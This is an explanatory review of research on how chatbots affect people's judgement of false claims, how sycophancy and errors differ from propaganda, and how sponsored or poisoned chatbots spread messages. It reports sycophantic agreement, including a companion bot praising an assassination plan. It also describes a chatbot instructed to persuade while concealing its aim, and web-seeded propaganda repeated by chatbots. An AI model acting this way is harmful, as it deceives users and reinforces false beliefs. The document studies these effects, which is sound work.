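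Chatbots are particularly weak on breaking news. In Glauser (2026), *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Johns Hopkins misinformation researcher Cameron Martel considers AI very helpful against well-debunked theories and often repeated myths, but is troubled that people also use it for unfolding events. Grok once wrongly stated that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines similar problems in the first days of that war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok failed to recognise some manipulated material, but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

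### Chatbots compared with web search

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compared chatbots with the search engines people might otherwise use to look up a claim. They asked 1,147 people in Britain how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control.

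Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, whichever tool they used. It widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units in the researchers' statistical model, compared with an average gap of 0.67. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the result as an almost identical increase in knowledge. People with a chatbot finished slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes instead of 19.8.

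The trial is good evidence that chatbots can inform people about politics, and it found no sign that they do worse than search, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 units as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02 units in the chatbots' favour, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. To show that the two tools were equivalent, the whole range would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The results are consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

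In a separate trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to what people learnt. This is compatible with the experiments in which such instructions changed people's opinions. Participants here were researching facts and rating specific statements, and a chatbot can push someone towards a policy without saying anything about those statements.

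Average accuracy can also hide losses on claims that a chatbot gets wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people checked claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about equally accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, much as invented evidence helped chatbots promote conspiracy theories.

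Web search is an imperfect standard for judging chatbots because it can turn up pages that repeat a false story. In five earlier experiments that Yazan and colleagues review, searching online to evaluate a news story made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

### Friendly wording

A conversational style can make false answers more believable. In a Penn State experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 participants to a more or a less conversational version of an AI health assistant that gave false answers. Each participant sent it one question from a list. Those who used the more conversational version found the false information more credible.

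Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition. It normally makes people warier of what a machine tells them. A chatty reply made people less likely to think of the assistant this way, so they trusted it more.

The experiment used only false answers, so it can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to believe whatever they read. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil (Colombia). A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants saw answers in a neutral tone, while others saw the same content with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!"

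The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasise this result, but the warm tone increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The warm tone had no clear effect on overall accuracy. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which helps them when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong.

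### Doubt, links and checking

Chatbots could help people decide which answers to trust by expressing doubt when they are likely to be wrong, but this doesn't always work. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's uncertainty about two false headlines made participants more likely to believe them, perhaps because "it is possible" sounded like partial support. Its uncertainty about true headlines did not significantly change belief in them.

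Yazan and colleagues also review an experiment on medical questions in which an AI system expressed uncertainty and participants could consult other sources. People who searched the web followed the AI less blindly and gave more accurate answers. Even so, people with access to the AI did worse overall than people without it.

Users can check an answer by following its source links, but many answers don't include any. Wack and Warren found that Grok named or linked a source in 30.4% of its replies, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8%, and gave no evidence in 9.8%. Even when an answer includes a link, the source may not support it. When ChatGPT named the wrong pope, it linked to a Wikipedia article about a Finnish broadcaster. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) proposes checking each statement in a cited answer against its source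 and rating the source's credibility, because a chatbot can accurately repeat an unreliable page.

People rarely follow the links chatbots provide. Yazan and colleagues instructed their experiment's chatbot to always include links, and used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Only 1% of the websites participants visited, excluding AI tools, came from the chatbot's links.

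Whether participants checked the answers in other ways depended mostly on the person. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that they could not tell which answers needed checking. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few.

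Checking didn't always help, either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so a web search could easily seem to confirm them. This made checking harder than it is in most everyday searches, but disputed claims can present the same problem.

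A built-in verification tool could make checking easier. Liao and Sundar gave one group of participants a small warning icon, another a button they could click to check the answer, a third a button they had to click before continuing, and a fourth no help. The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. McVerry reports that trust fell only among those who clicked a button to check. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, but that concern does not apply to the group that had to click.

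This experiment included no correct answers, so it can't show whether the tool would also have reduced belief in them. Suspicion can have that effect. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people rated how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in this rating was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly. When the chatbot was right, the same increase was associated with almost four-fifths lower odds. People gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

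Trust had the opposite pattern, helping people when the chatbot was right and hurting them when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out, as expected from the reliance formula when a chatbot is right only half the time. In contrast, people who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots and AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly less accurate when it was right. Good judgment would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not assign familiarity at random, so other differences between people could explain the result.

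## What remains when the chatbot is gone

People judge claims better while they can read an accurate chatbot's answers. In the few studies that later tested the same people on new claims without the chatbot, this advantage had disappeared. The evidence that chatbots leave people worse at judging claims is much weaker, because the studies that suggest this either had no comparison group or found effects too small to measure reliably.

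### A corrected belief, a method and a habit

One experiment used a photograph of a 2020 parade for Donald Trump in Amish Ohio, with a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024. Suppose a chatbot points out the mismatch to a user. A month later, she might still know that the claim was false, which is a lasting correction. She might have learnt to look up where a photograph first appeared, a method she can use again. Or she might come to depend on the chatbot to do this for her, and stop looking closely until it answers.

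People can keep a corrected belief without learning how to check other claims. A pupil can remember for years that 17 × 24 is 408 and still be unable to work out 18 × 24. The conversations that lowered belief in conspiracy theories for two months show that corrections can last, but they don't show that the believers could check the next theory themselves.

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, distinguish "object-level learning", a lasting correction, from "metalearning", a method that people can apply to new claims. They also point out that when people are retested on old claims, their second ratings reflect familiarity as well as what they learnt, because people tend to rate a statement as truer once they have seen it, whether or not it is true.

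Dependence is harder to identify, because accuracy without the chatbot can fall for several reasons. To tell them apart, researchers need a control group of similar people who never used the chatbot. If users have lost skill, they should do worse than the control group on new claims, even days later. If they still have the skill but try less after getting help, they should do worse right after a session and recover after a break. If the chatbot's benefit fades, their accuracy should fall to the control group's level, but no further.

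### A month with a chatbot that was always right

For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for a month. The participants judged headlines with images, half real news and half AI-generated fakes, in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and had instructions to persuade people of the correct answer.

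Accuracy with the chatbot averaged 21 percentage points higher than before the conversation. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with a right answer kept it in 99%. These results are a best case, because the researchers removed the six of their 55 original items that their system misclassified, so participants could safely follow the chatbot on all the rest. A chatbot that was wrong on six of 55 items, about 11%, would probably have led some people to wrong answers.

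The study is best known for a decline of 15.3 percentage points in unassisted accuracy. That figure comes only from the tests at the end of each session.

| When people judged items alone | Change in accuracy, week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (plausible range −15.3 to +1.7) |
| End of the session, after using the chatbot | −15.3 points |

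Accuracy at the start of a session is the better measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. It rose slightly in week 2, then fell by an amount that could be due to chance. The range of plausible changes includes at most a small improvement, so the sessions probably did not teach people to spot fakes, but the results don't establish that people got worse.

Accuracy at the end of a session clearly fell. People seem to have partly recovered by the next session, so the decline looks more like reduced effort or tiredness than a lasting loss of skill. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependency and fatigue as possible causes.

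They also acknowledge the study's main weakness, which is that nobody did the same tasks for a month without a chatbot. People may pay less attention by the third 40-minute session of any repetitive task, especially near the end. A control group would have shown how much of the decline came from inattention.

Item difficulty is another possible cause. Each person's end-of-session score came from only four new items, and the items changed from week to week. The researchers picked items at random, which reduces the risk that one week's were much harder, but their analysis adjusted only for differences between people, not for differences between items.

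Nearly all of the decline was on fakes, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, compared with 1.5 points on real news. If people had just become more willing to call everything real, their accuracy on real news should have risen. If they had started guessing out of boredom, it should have fallen along with their accuracy on fakes. People may have become less alert to fakes, or the fakes may have become harder to spot.

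Over the month, the share of participants' messages that contained phrases of agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the share with phrases that suggested independent thinking stayed at around 7%. The researchers see this as a sign of growing reliance. But it is reasonable to agree more often with an adviser that has always been right, and the chatbot also asked people fewer questions as the weeks went on.

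Participants' written comments are just as hard to interpret. The researchers classed 14 of the 67 as having become dependent on the chatbot, and quoted one who wrote, "I was fairly passive in this process". But they also used that participant's comment to illustrate a different group, people who had grown more sceptical of the chatbot. They say that the 18 people who came to believe the chatbot was teaching them got worse, but the published decline is an average for all the participants.

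Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. The study is relevant because it tested unassisted performance, but the doctors had a practised professional skill to lose, whereas most people have never learnt a systematic way to check news. Research on other tasks suggests that some skills recover once people stop using a tool and others don't.

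### A week after one session

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) had a control group and a much larger sample. The researchers randomly assigned about 4,280 people in the United States, India and Singapore to four groups. Participants saw genuine photographs with misleading captions, such as the one of the Amish parade. One group received links to sources, another a written explanation and a third a chatbot, while the control group saw unrelated news. The chatbot asked questions about the image, its original caption and the source, and gave a verdict only at the end.

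The chatbot and control groups together had about 2,200 people. Right after the session, the chatbot group scored 3.27 for discernment on a scale from 1 to 5, and the control group scored 3.21. The difference was statistically significant but very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.097). The links and explanation groups scored in between, and neither differed significantly from the control group. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

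The discernment score may be partly misleading. The researchers describe all six items as misinformation in one place but say in another that some were true. If most of them were false, a higher score could reflect greater suspicion as well as better discernment.

A week later, the researchers retested 2,142 people from the four groups. The table shows the change in each group's score minus the change in the control group's score.

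| Country | Links | Written explanation | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.098 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| India | −0.026 | +0.024 | −0.163 |
| Singapore | −0.031 | −0.072 | −0.145 |
| All three | +0.017 | −0.014 | −0.100 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The combined result for the chatbot comes closest, with p = .090. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 49% chance of detecting a true decline of that size.

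Fading alone could account for the decline. The chatbot group started 0.062 points ahead of the control group, so losing that lead completely would produce a relative change of −0.062. The measured change was −0.100, which would put the chatbot group 0.038 points behind:

0.062 − 0.100 = −0.038

The plausible range for the change is about −0.22 to +0.02. Both a complete fading of the initial lead and a real loss of skill fall well within that range. The calculation is approximate because the people who returned for the retest may have started with a larger or smaller lead than the whole group.

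#### Differences between countries

Jaidka and colleagues find more support for a real loss in India and Singapore. In India, they also measured the change using only the last false claim each person judged in the first session as the baseline. By that measure, the chatbot group fell 0.53 points further than the control group (p = .0008). But a single claim is a narrow baseline, and if the chatbot had just corrected it, much of the drop may be that correction fading. The links and explanation groups also fell about a quarter of a point further than the control group, though those differences were not significant.

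The study's best evidence for a loss of skill comes from India, where the decline was about as large on claims that people had not seen before. Fading memories of particular corrections would not explain that. However, the result in India using all the first-session claims was not significant (p = .075).

In the Singapore study, the chatbot group did worse than the control group only on claims it had seen before. That result comes from 113 people. On new claims, the chatbot group did slightly better, whereas a loss of skill would have made it do worse.

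The chatbot had no consistent effect in the United States. All three groups that had received help improved by roughly half a point more than the control group on repeated claims, but not on new ones. The researchers attribute this to repetition, but repetition alone should have helped the control group just as much. People may instead have remembered the corrections, in which case they kept a corrected belief without learning a method for judging claims.

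The researchers found no evidence that the effects differed between countries (p = .77), so the contrasting results could be chance variation around the same small effect in each country, or around no effect. The study found no lasting benefit from a single session with the chatbot and only weak evidence of harm.

### Feeling better informed

Jaidka and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* (Jaidka and Furniturewala, 2025), in which 894 people in the United States and India got political news either as a list or through a chatbot. People who used a chatbot with articles selected by GPT-4o reported learning more and were more confident, but scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on a measure of misinformation. If they really had become less discerning, their greater confidence would be worrying,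 because people who feel well informed have less reason to check claims.

The choice of articles may have mattered as much as the conversation. People who saw a plain list of articles selected by GPT-4o also scored lower on the misinformation measure, by almost as much, although that difference was not significant. People whose chatbot used articles from Google News scored only slightly lower.

It is also unclear whether a lower score on the measure is better or worse. One table in the supplement labels the measure susceptibility to misinformation, where lower is better, and another labels it discernment, where lower is worse. The abstract says that discernment fell, with greater declines in accuracy among participants who weren't men, but the table labelled discernment shows the decline among men. Until the researchers resolve this, the study is poor evidence that chatbots reduce discernment.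 It also did not test whether any effect lasted.

### Designs meant to teach

Ordinary chatbots explain a lot, but their users may not learn to do without them. Churina and colleagues cite an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, which found that the chatbot taught the user something in two-thirds of them. They also cite a test of how well AI assistants encourage learning, in which even the best model scored below 50%. Researchers have tried several ways to get people to do more of the reasoning themselves.

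#### Asking before telling

In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be worse at spotting fakes while using it, but somewhat better afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This would make sense if questions slow people down at first but help them learn. However, the later link was barely significant (p = .047), and the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies at several points, so some would probably look helpful by chance. Guiding questions were even more strongly linked to accuracy before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

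Furniturewala and colleagues built a tutoring chatbot that asked questions and withheld the answers. Longer conversations with it mainly helped reflective people who felt capable of understanding politics, so asking questions may help least with people who find the subject difficult. The researchers did not test whether the gains lasted or carried over to new questions.

Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot also asked questions before giving answers, and people who used it had no measurable advantage a week later. But many of them may have done little of the intended reasoning. The procedure had five steps, yet the average conversation had only 3.4 messages. When the chatbot asked one participant in India why a photograph matched its caption, the participant replied, "Yeah right." The chatbot treated this as scepticism and moved on. Other participants complained about slow and repetitive replies.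 A chatbot that responded better to people's answers might teach them more.

#### Withholding the verdict

Churina and colleagues tested a chatbot called Althea in a study with 961 participants. One group could use it to look into a claim's source, find existing fact-checks, compare the arguments on each side and break the claim into smaller questions. Althea asked this group for a provisional judgment after each step and never gave them a verdict. A second group received Althea's verdict with a summary of the evidence, and a third read unrelated news. A fourth group received instructions on how to check a claim and did all the searching themselves, without AI.

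Both versions of Althea immediately raised accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with reading unrelated news, roughly ten times the gain from Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot. Ten days later, participants judged new claims without Althea. Neither Althea group did better than the people who had read unrelated news, so withholding the verdict had not taught people a method they could use alone.

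The people who had searched for themselves still had a large advantage on the new claims. One possible reason is that they had practised finding and comparing sources, while Althea had done that for the others. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots and web search inform people about equally well in the short term, but the two could differ in how much practice they give.

However, the researchers randomly assigned people to the other three groups in the first phase and added the self-search group in a second, so the people who searched for themselves may have been more capable or motivated from the start. The result is a good reason to run a fully randomised comparison, but it doesn't yet show that searching builds lasting skill.

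#### Practice and instruction

Rani and colleagues' study can also be seen as a test of practice with feedback. Participants gave an answer, learnt from the chatbot whether they were right and why, and then tried again with new items. They did not improve, but each person received feedback on only 12 items over a month, which is very little practice. The feedback also focused on whether each item was real, and people might learn more from feedback on how they had checked it.

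Teaching people to check sources has a longer history. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Jaidka and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that lessons in lateral reading improve how people evaluate sources, but that gains in media literacy wear off without reinforcement. An hour of in-person media literacy training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. The effects of games and short messages that warn people about manipulation can last for weeks, though Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis suggests that the game Bad News mostly makes players more sceptical rather than more discerning.

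Telling people to search isn't enough, because searching can make a false story seem more credible. One proposed explanation, described in *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025), is that people often copy distinctive words from the false article into their search, and reliable sources may not use those words. The search then leads to a "data void", where most of the available pages are low-quality and support the story. In research summarised by Nieman Lab, the harm was greatest among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information. Someone checking the caption about Amish voters might do better to search for official registration figures than to paste in the caption.

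Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that would demonstrate how to check a claim from start to finish, then leave out more steps with each new claim over several sessions. For example, it might find the original caption of the first photograph itself, ask the user to find the caption of the second, and eventually only comment while the user does the whole check. The researchers have not tested this design. A good trial would randomly assign some people to the chatbot and others to written instructions and a search engine, because in the Althea study only the people who searched for themselves still had an advantage on new claims.

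## How these effects differ from deliberate propaganda

A propagandist decides what an audience should believe and then tries to make them believe it. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user already thinks, and a chatbot's mistakes usually benefit nobody. All three can leave people with false beliefs, but those beliefs spread differently and need different remedies. These distinctions no longer apply when a company, campaign or government uses a chatbot to promote its own conclusion.

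### What counts as propaganda

In *Propaganda & Persuasion*, Jowett and O'Donnell (2015) define propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do, to get a response that serves the propagandist. They treat the benefit to the propagandist as the key part of the definition, though the audience may gain something too. During the Cold War, people in communist countries listened to Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, for news. The station gave them news, but presented it in a way that favoured the United States, democracy and capitalism.

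On this definition, propaganda can be accurate and open about its source, which Jowett and O'Donnell call white propaganda. Black propaganda hides or fakes its source and spreads lies, and grey propaganda falls in between. In the Second World War, Germany ran a radio station and pretended it belonged to discontented Britons. Its programmes opened with "Loch Lomond", closed with "God Save the King", and carried war news meant to lower British morale.

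In *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, Stanley (2016) focuses more on how propaganda uses political ideals, especially in undermining propaganda, an argument that appeals to an ideal to promote a goal that damages it. One of his examples is oil companies that set up their own "science" institutes to promote anti-science policies. *Propaganda and Democracy*, VoegelinView's review of Stanley's book, notes that the speaker may be sincere and the facts may be true. Leiter and Leiter, in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, object that most readers don't understand "propaganda" this way.

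Propaganda usually involves an actor who chooses a message to serve a goal and directs it at an audience, often with some concealment. Jacques Ellul, a French thinker, is sometimes cited for a broader view. He regarded nearly all biased messages as propaganda, even when the bias was unconscious, and this would easily include a sycophantic chatbot's messages. But the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* reproduces one of Ellul's definitions that refers to an organised group that wants people to take part in its actions. Jowett and O'Donnell find his broad usage unhelpful because it makes propaganda hard to identify.

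### Who chooses the conclusion

If one person tells a sycophantic chatbot that artificial sweeteners cause heart disease, and another tells it that they are harmless, it will agree with both. A soft-drink company running a propaganda campaign would want both people to believe sweeteners are harmless.

Chatbot sycophancy differs from propaganda in that no one chose the conclusion in advance. Propaganda can also give different people different messages. Jowett and O'Donnell describe jihadist websites that tried to intimidate some readers and mobilise others, and both messages served the same movement.

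The user also contributes more to the result than the target of propaganda does. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025; published in a journal in 2026), a philosophy paper, argues that people can "hallucinate with" a chatbot as well as be misled by one. It draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person, their tools and other people. For example, a long-married couple may piece together memories of a holiday that neither could fully remember alone. If they share a false memory, each makes the other surer of it.

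Osler describes two ways errors can enter a conversation with a chatbot. In one, the chatbot introduces the error. She imagines a man who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York and searches Manhattan for a museum it has invented. In the other, the user introduces the error and the chatbot builds on it. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It replied that this was "very wise" and that he was "very well trained". On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Assessors later judged that he had psychosis.

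The same process could affect a contested factual claim. Osler gives the example of someone convinced that an election was stolen, who uses a chatbot to work out how the fraud happened and who was responsible. The chatbot supplies plausible details for a conclusion the user has already reached. A conspiracy group could do this too, but the person would first have to find one. Osler adds that a chatbot's polished writing seems authoritative and its friendly replies make a private belief feel shared.

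Her argument rests on reported cases and thought experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens. She also says it is speculative that the chatbot's replies helped lead Chail to act on his delusion.

An audience can also help build propaganda. O'Shaughnessy, whom Jowett and O'Donnell discuss, calls it a "co-production" with willing participants. A demagogue's listeners may bring their own grievances, but the demagogue has already decided where those grievances should lead.

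| | Propaganda | Sycophancy | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the conclusion | The sponsor | The user | Nobody |
| Who gains if people believe it | The sponsor | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
| Who hears the same conclusion | The target audience | People who already hold it | People who ask similar questions |

### What each would look like in data

Suppose half of a population thinks a false claim has a 40% chance of being true, and the other half thinks it has a 60% chance. The invented figures below show how their beliefs might change.

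| | First half | Second half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| After propaganda for the claim | 50% | 70% | 60% | 20 points |
| After sycophantic conversations | 35% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |
| After a chatbot error that supports the claim | 50% | 70% | 60% | 20 points |

Researchers who measured the same people twice could separate the two kinds of movement with a simple equation:

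change in belief = a + b × (starting belief − average starting belief)

Here, a is the shift everyone shares, and b measures how much a person's change depends on where they started. Propaganda and the shared error both give a = 10 and b = 0. Sycophancy gives a = 0 and b = 0.5, because people who started 10 points above the average rose by 5 and people who started 10 points below it fell by 5. A survey that reported only the average change would miss the effect of sycophancy. Researchers would also need a comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot, because regression to the mean makes b negative even when nothing has influenced anyone.

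Ordinary chatbots may not produce this sycophantic pattern. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which would make b negative. Propaganda can also move people in different directions, since a sponsor may want to divide an audience. A widening gap is therefore a reason to look for sycophancy, but not proof of it.

Propaganda and shared errors look identical in the table, so researchers would have to compare many claims. If a chatbot spread 20 unrelated errors on a two-sided issue, and each was equally likely to help either side, the probability that 18 or more would help one particular side would be about 1 in 5,000. Such a result would make chance an unlikely explanation, but it wouldn't prove intent, because the model's training text might lean the same way. Evidence of a sponsor would have to come from payments,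 instructions or coordinated publishing.

The timing and spread of a false claim could help distinguish a chatbot's mistake from propaganda. A mistake peculiar to one model should appear among that model's users and become less common after the developer corrects it. A propaganda campaign should usually also reach people who get their information elsewhere, unless its sponsor controls the model.

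Exposing the sponsor and its methods can weaken propaganda. This doesn't help against ordinary sycophancy, because there is no sponsor to expose. Developers could instead ask a model the same factual question as users with opposite opinions, check whether it presents the same evidence to both, and retrain it or change its instructions if it doesn't.

When a chatbot gives many users the same wrong answer, one correction to the model or its sources can help everyone who asks. Users could also consult a second chatbot, but this works only if the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong about 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when their errors are identical.

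### Chatbots working for a sponsor

An organisation that puts a chatbot on its website or app can give it instructions that users never see. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to win support for an assigned policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this aim. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Because this chatbot had a sponsor (at least in the experiment's story), a chosen conclusion, an audience and a concealed instruction, it fits Jowett and O'Donnell's definition of propaganda much better than sycophancy does.

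Models also vary in what they will promote. When Costello and colleagues told several chatbots to argue for conspiracy theories, most complied, but GPT-5.2 usually didn't.

Jowett and O'Donnell distinguish propaganda from persuasion, which they see as interactive and as trying to meet the needs of both sides. A sponsored chatbot complicates that distinction because it can answer objections and give the user facts they wanted, while its instructions keep it arguing for the same conclusion whatever the user says.

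Debunking chatbots resemble propaganda in form. Their designers choose the conclusion in advance, and in some experiments don't tell participants that the chatbot will try to change their minds. Jowett and O'Donnell mention a British Library exhibition on propaganda that included warnings about disease and lessons in road safety. Propaganda can therefore move people towards the truth or away from it, but in either case someone has selected the evidence to support a conclusion.

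#### Influence by developers and governments

Developers influence answers through training as well as instructions. Before their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked GPT-5.6 Terra to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". It refused in five of ten trials. When they changed the ending to say that some lower-income people might pay more, it complied in all ten. A user who got a refusal would not have known whether it reflected the company's policy, general caution or an accident of wording.

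Osler retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Clowes that shows how a company could influence people without stating anything false. A man relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The company changes the free version to list the city's ten most popular places instead, and he starts visiting those without realising his own list has gone. A chatbot company could similarly change which studies or products its answers mention first. If it did this to promote a conclusion that suited its interests, it would be acting as a propagandist.

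Governments can also pressure companies to leave out information. Jowett and O'Donnell recount that China required Google to censor search results on subjects such as the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Google asked to run an uncensored search engine, and China refused. In March 2010 the company moved its Chinese service to Hong Kong, but the government blocked searches from the mainland for forbidden subjects. A government could make similar demands of a chatbot company. Users might find this censorship harder to detect than a blocked page, because a chatbot can leave out a fact and still give a fluent answer.

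Researchers could look for this kind of influence by asking models from different countries the same questions in several languages. Consistent differences in the answers on subjects sensitive to one government would be suspicious, though they could also come from differences in the available text.

### Campaigns that publish material for chatbots to repeat

A campaign can influence a chatbot's answers without any access to the model. Before the United States entered the Second World War, British intelligence supplied material to WRUL, a New York radio station that had a rule against broadcasting anything that had not appeared in the American press. According to Jowett and O'Donnell, the British got around this rule by placing their material in friendly newspapers and then quoting it on air, so that listeners heard British claims that seemed to come from American newspapers.

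A propaganda campaign could publish a false claim on many websites so that chatbots find it when they search the web. The user may never learn who first made the claim.

NewsGuard has audited chatbots for false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. Other researchers attribute chatbots' repetition of such claims mainly to gaps in reliable coverage. Propaganda and gaps in coverage may both contribute, since a few propaganda pages will have little influence on search results if reputable outlets have written many articles about a claim, but may be all the search finds if those outlets have written nothing.

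An audit that asks chatbots about false claims a propaganda campaign has already promoted concentrates on the questions where the campaign is most likely to succeed. The rate at which chatbots repeat those claims can reveal a weakness in the chatbots, but not how often ordinary users encounter the claims. A chatbot may also have learnt a claim from another website that repeated it, rather than directly from the campaign.

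Researchers could test this better by asking a chatbot about the same claims with the campaign's websites blocked, then with the sites unblocked and accurate articles added. If blocking the sites greatly reduced how often the chatbot repeated the claims, the campaign's pages would be an important cause. If adding accurate articles worked just as well, publishing them would be a good remedy even while the campaign continued. Blocking known sites is quicker and takes less work than publishing accurate articles, but a campaign can open new sites. Accurate articles also protect people against false claims that no campaign has planted.

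### Whether concealment matters

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people are less persuaded when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. In late July 2026 they randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to three groups. Each person rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. Everyone knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, and the chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups.

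| Group | What participants saw | Rise in support on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label and purpose | The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them little new information, since at least 98% of people in every group recognised that they had been talking to an AI.

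Disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. Participants in the disclosure group saw a card saying that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit it. The card quoted some of the instructions, and a banner repeated the warning throughout the chat. These participants argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative. They were no angrier and didn't leave the conversation sooner, but they judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

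In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they warned people that a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory.

The two studies may still agree. In the policy experiment, disclosing the purpose reduced the effect by about 54%, with a plausible range of roughly 35% to 73%. In the conspiracy experiment, the range was from a 56% reduction to a modest increase. A reduction of 35% to 56% would fit both. It would probably be near the lower end, because Costello and colleagues estimated at least a 97% chance that the effect in the warned group was at least half the standard effect.

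If the effects really do differ, there are several possible reasons. The policy experiment's disclosure was much stronger. It stayed on screen and revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which may have bothered people more than the attempt to persuade them. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot's purpose was fairly obvious once it started arguing against someone's theory, so a warning gave people less new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier advertising research in which disclosure mattered less when the persuasive purpose was already clear.

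How much a chatbot's aim matters may also depend on the kind of argument it makes. A list of benefits is weaker evidence for a policy once people know that someone has left out the costs. But if a chatbot explains that a horizontal rod held up the flag on the moon, the explanation is just as strong whatever the chatbot's aim. Readers who understood this would discount one-sided lists more than specific rebuttals.

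Researchers could choose between these explanations by running one experiment with both policies and conspiracy theories. Within each topic, they would randomly assign people to no warning, a short statement of the chatbot's aim, or that statement plus a disclosure that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. If concealment is what bothers people, the third version should work best for both topics. If the kind of argument matters more, both warnings should have a larger effect on policies than on conspiracy theories. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take roughly four to five times as many people in each group as *Just the Facts* had.

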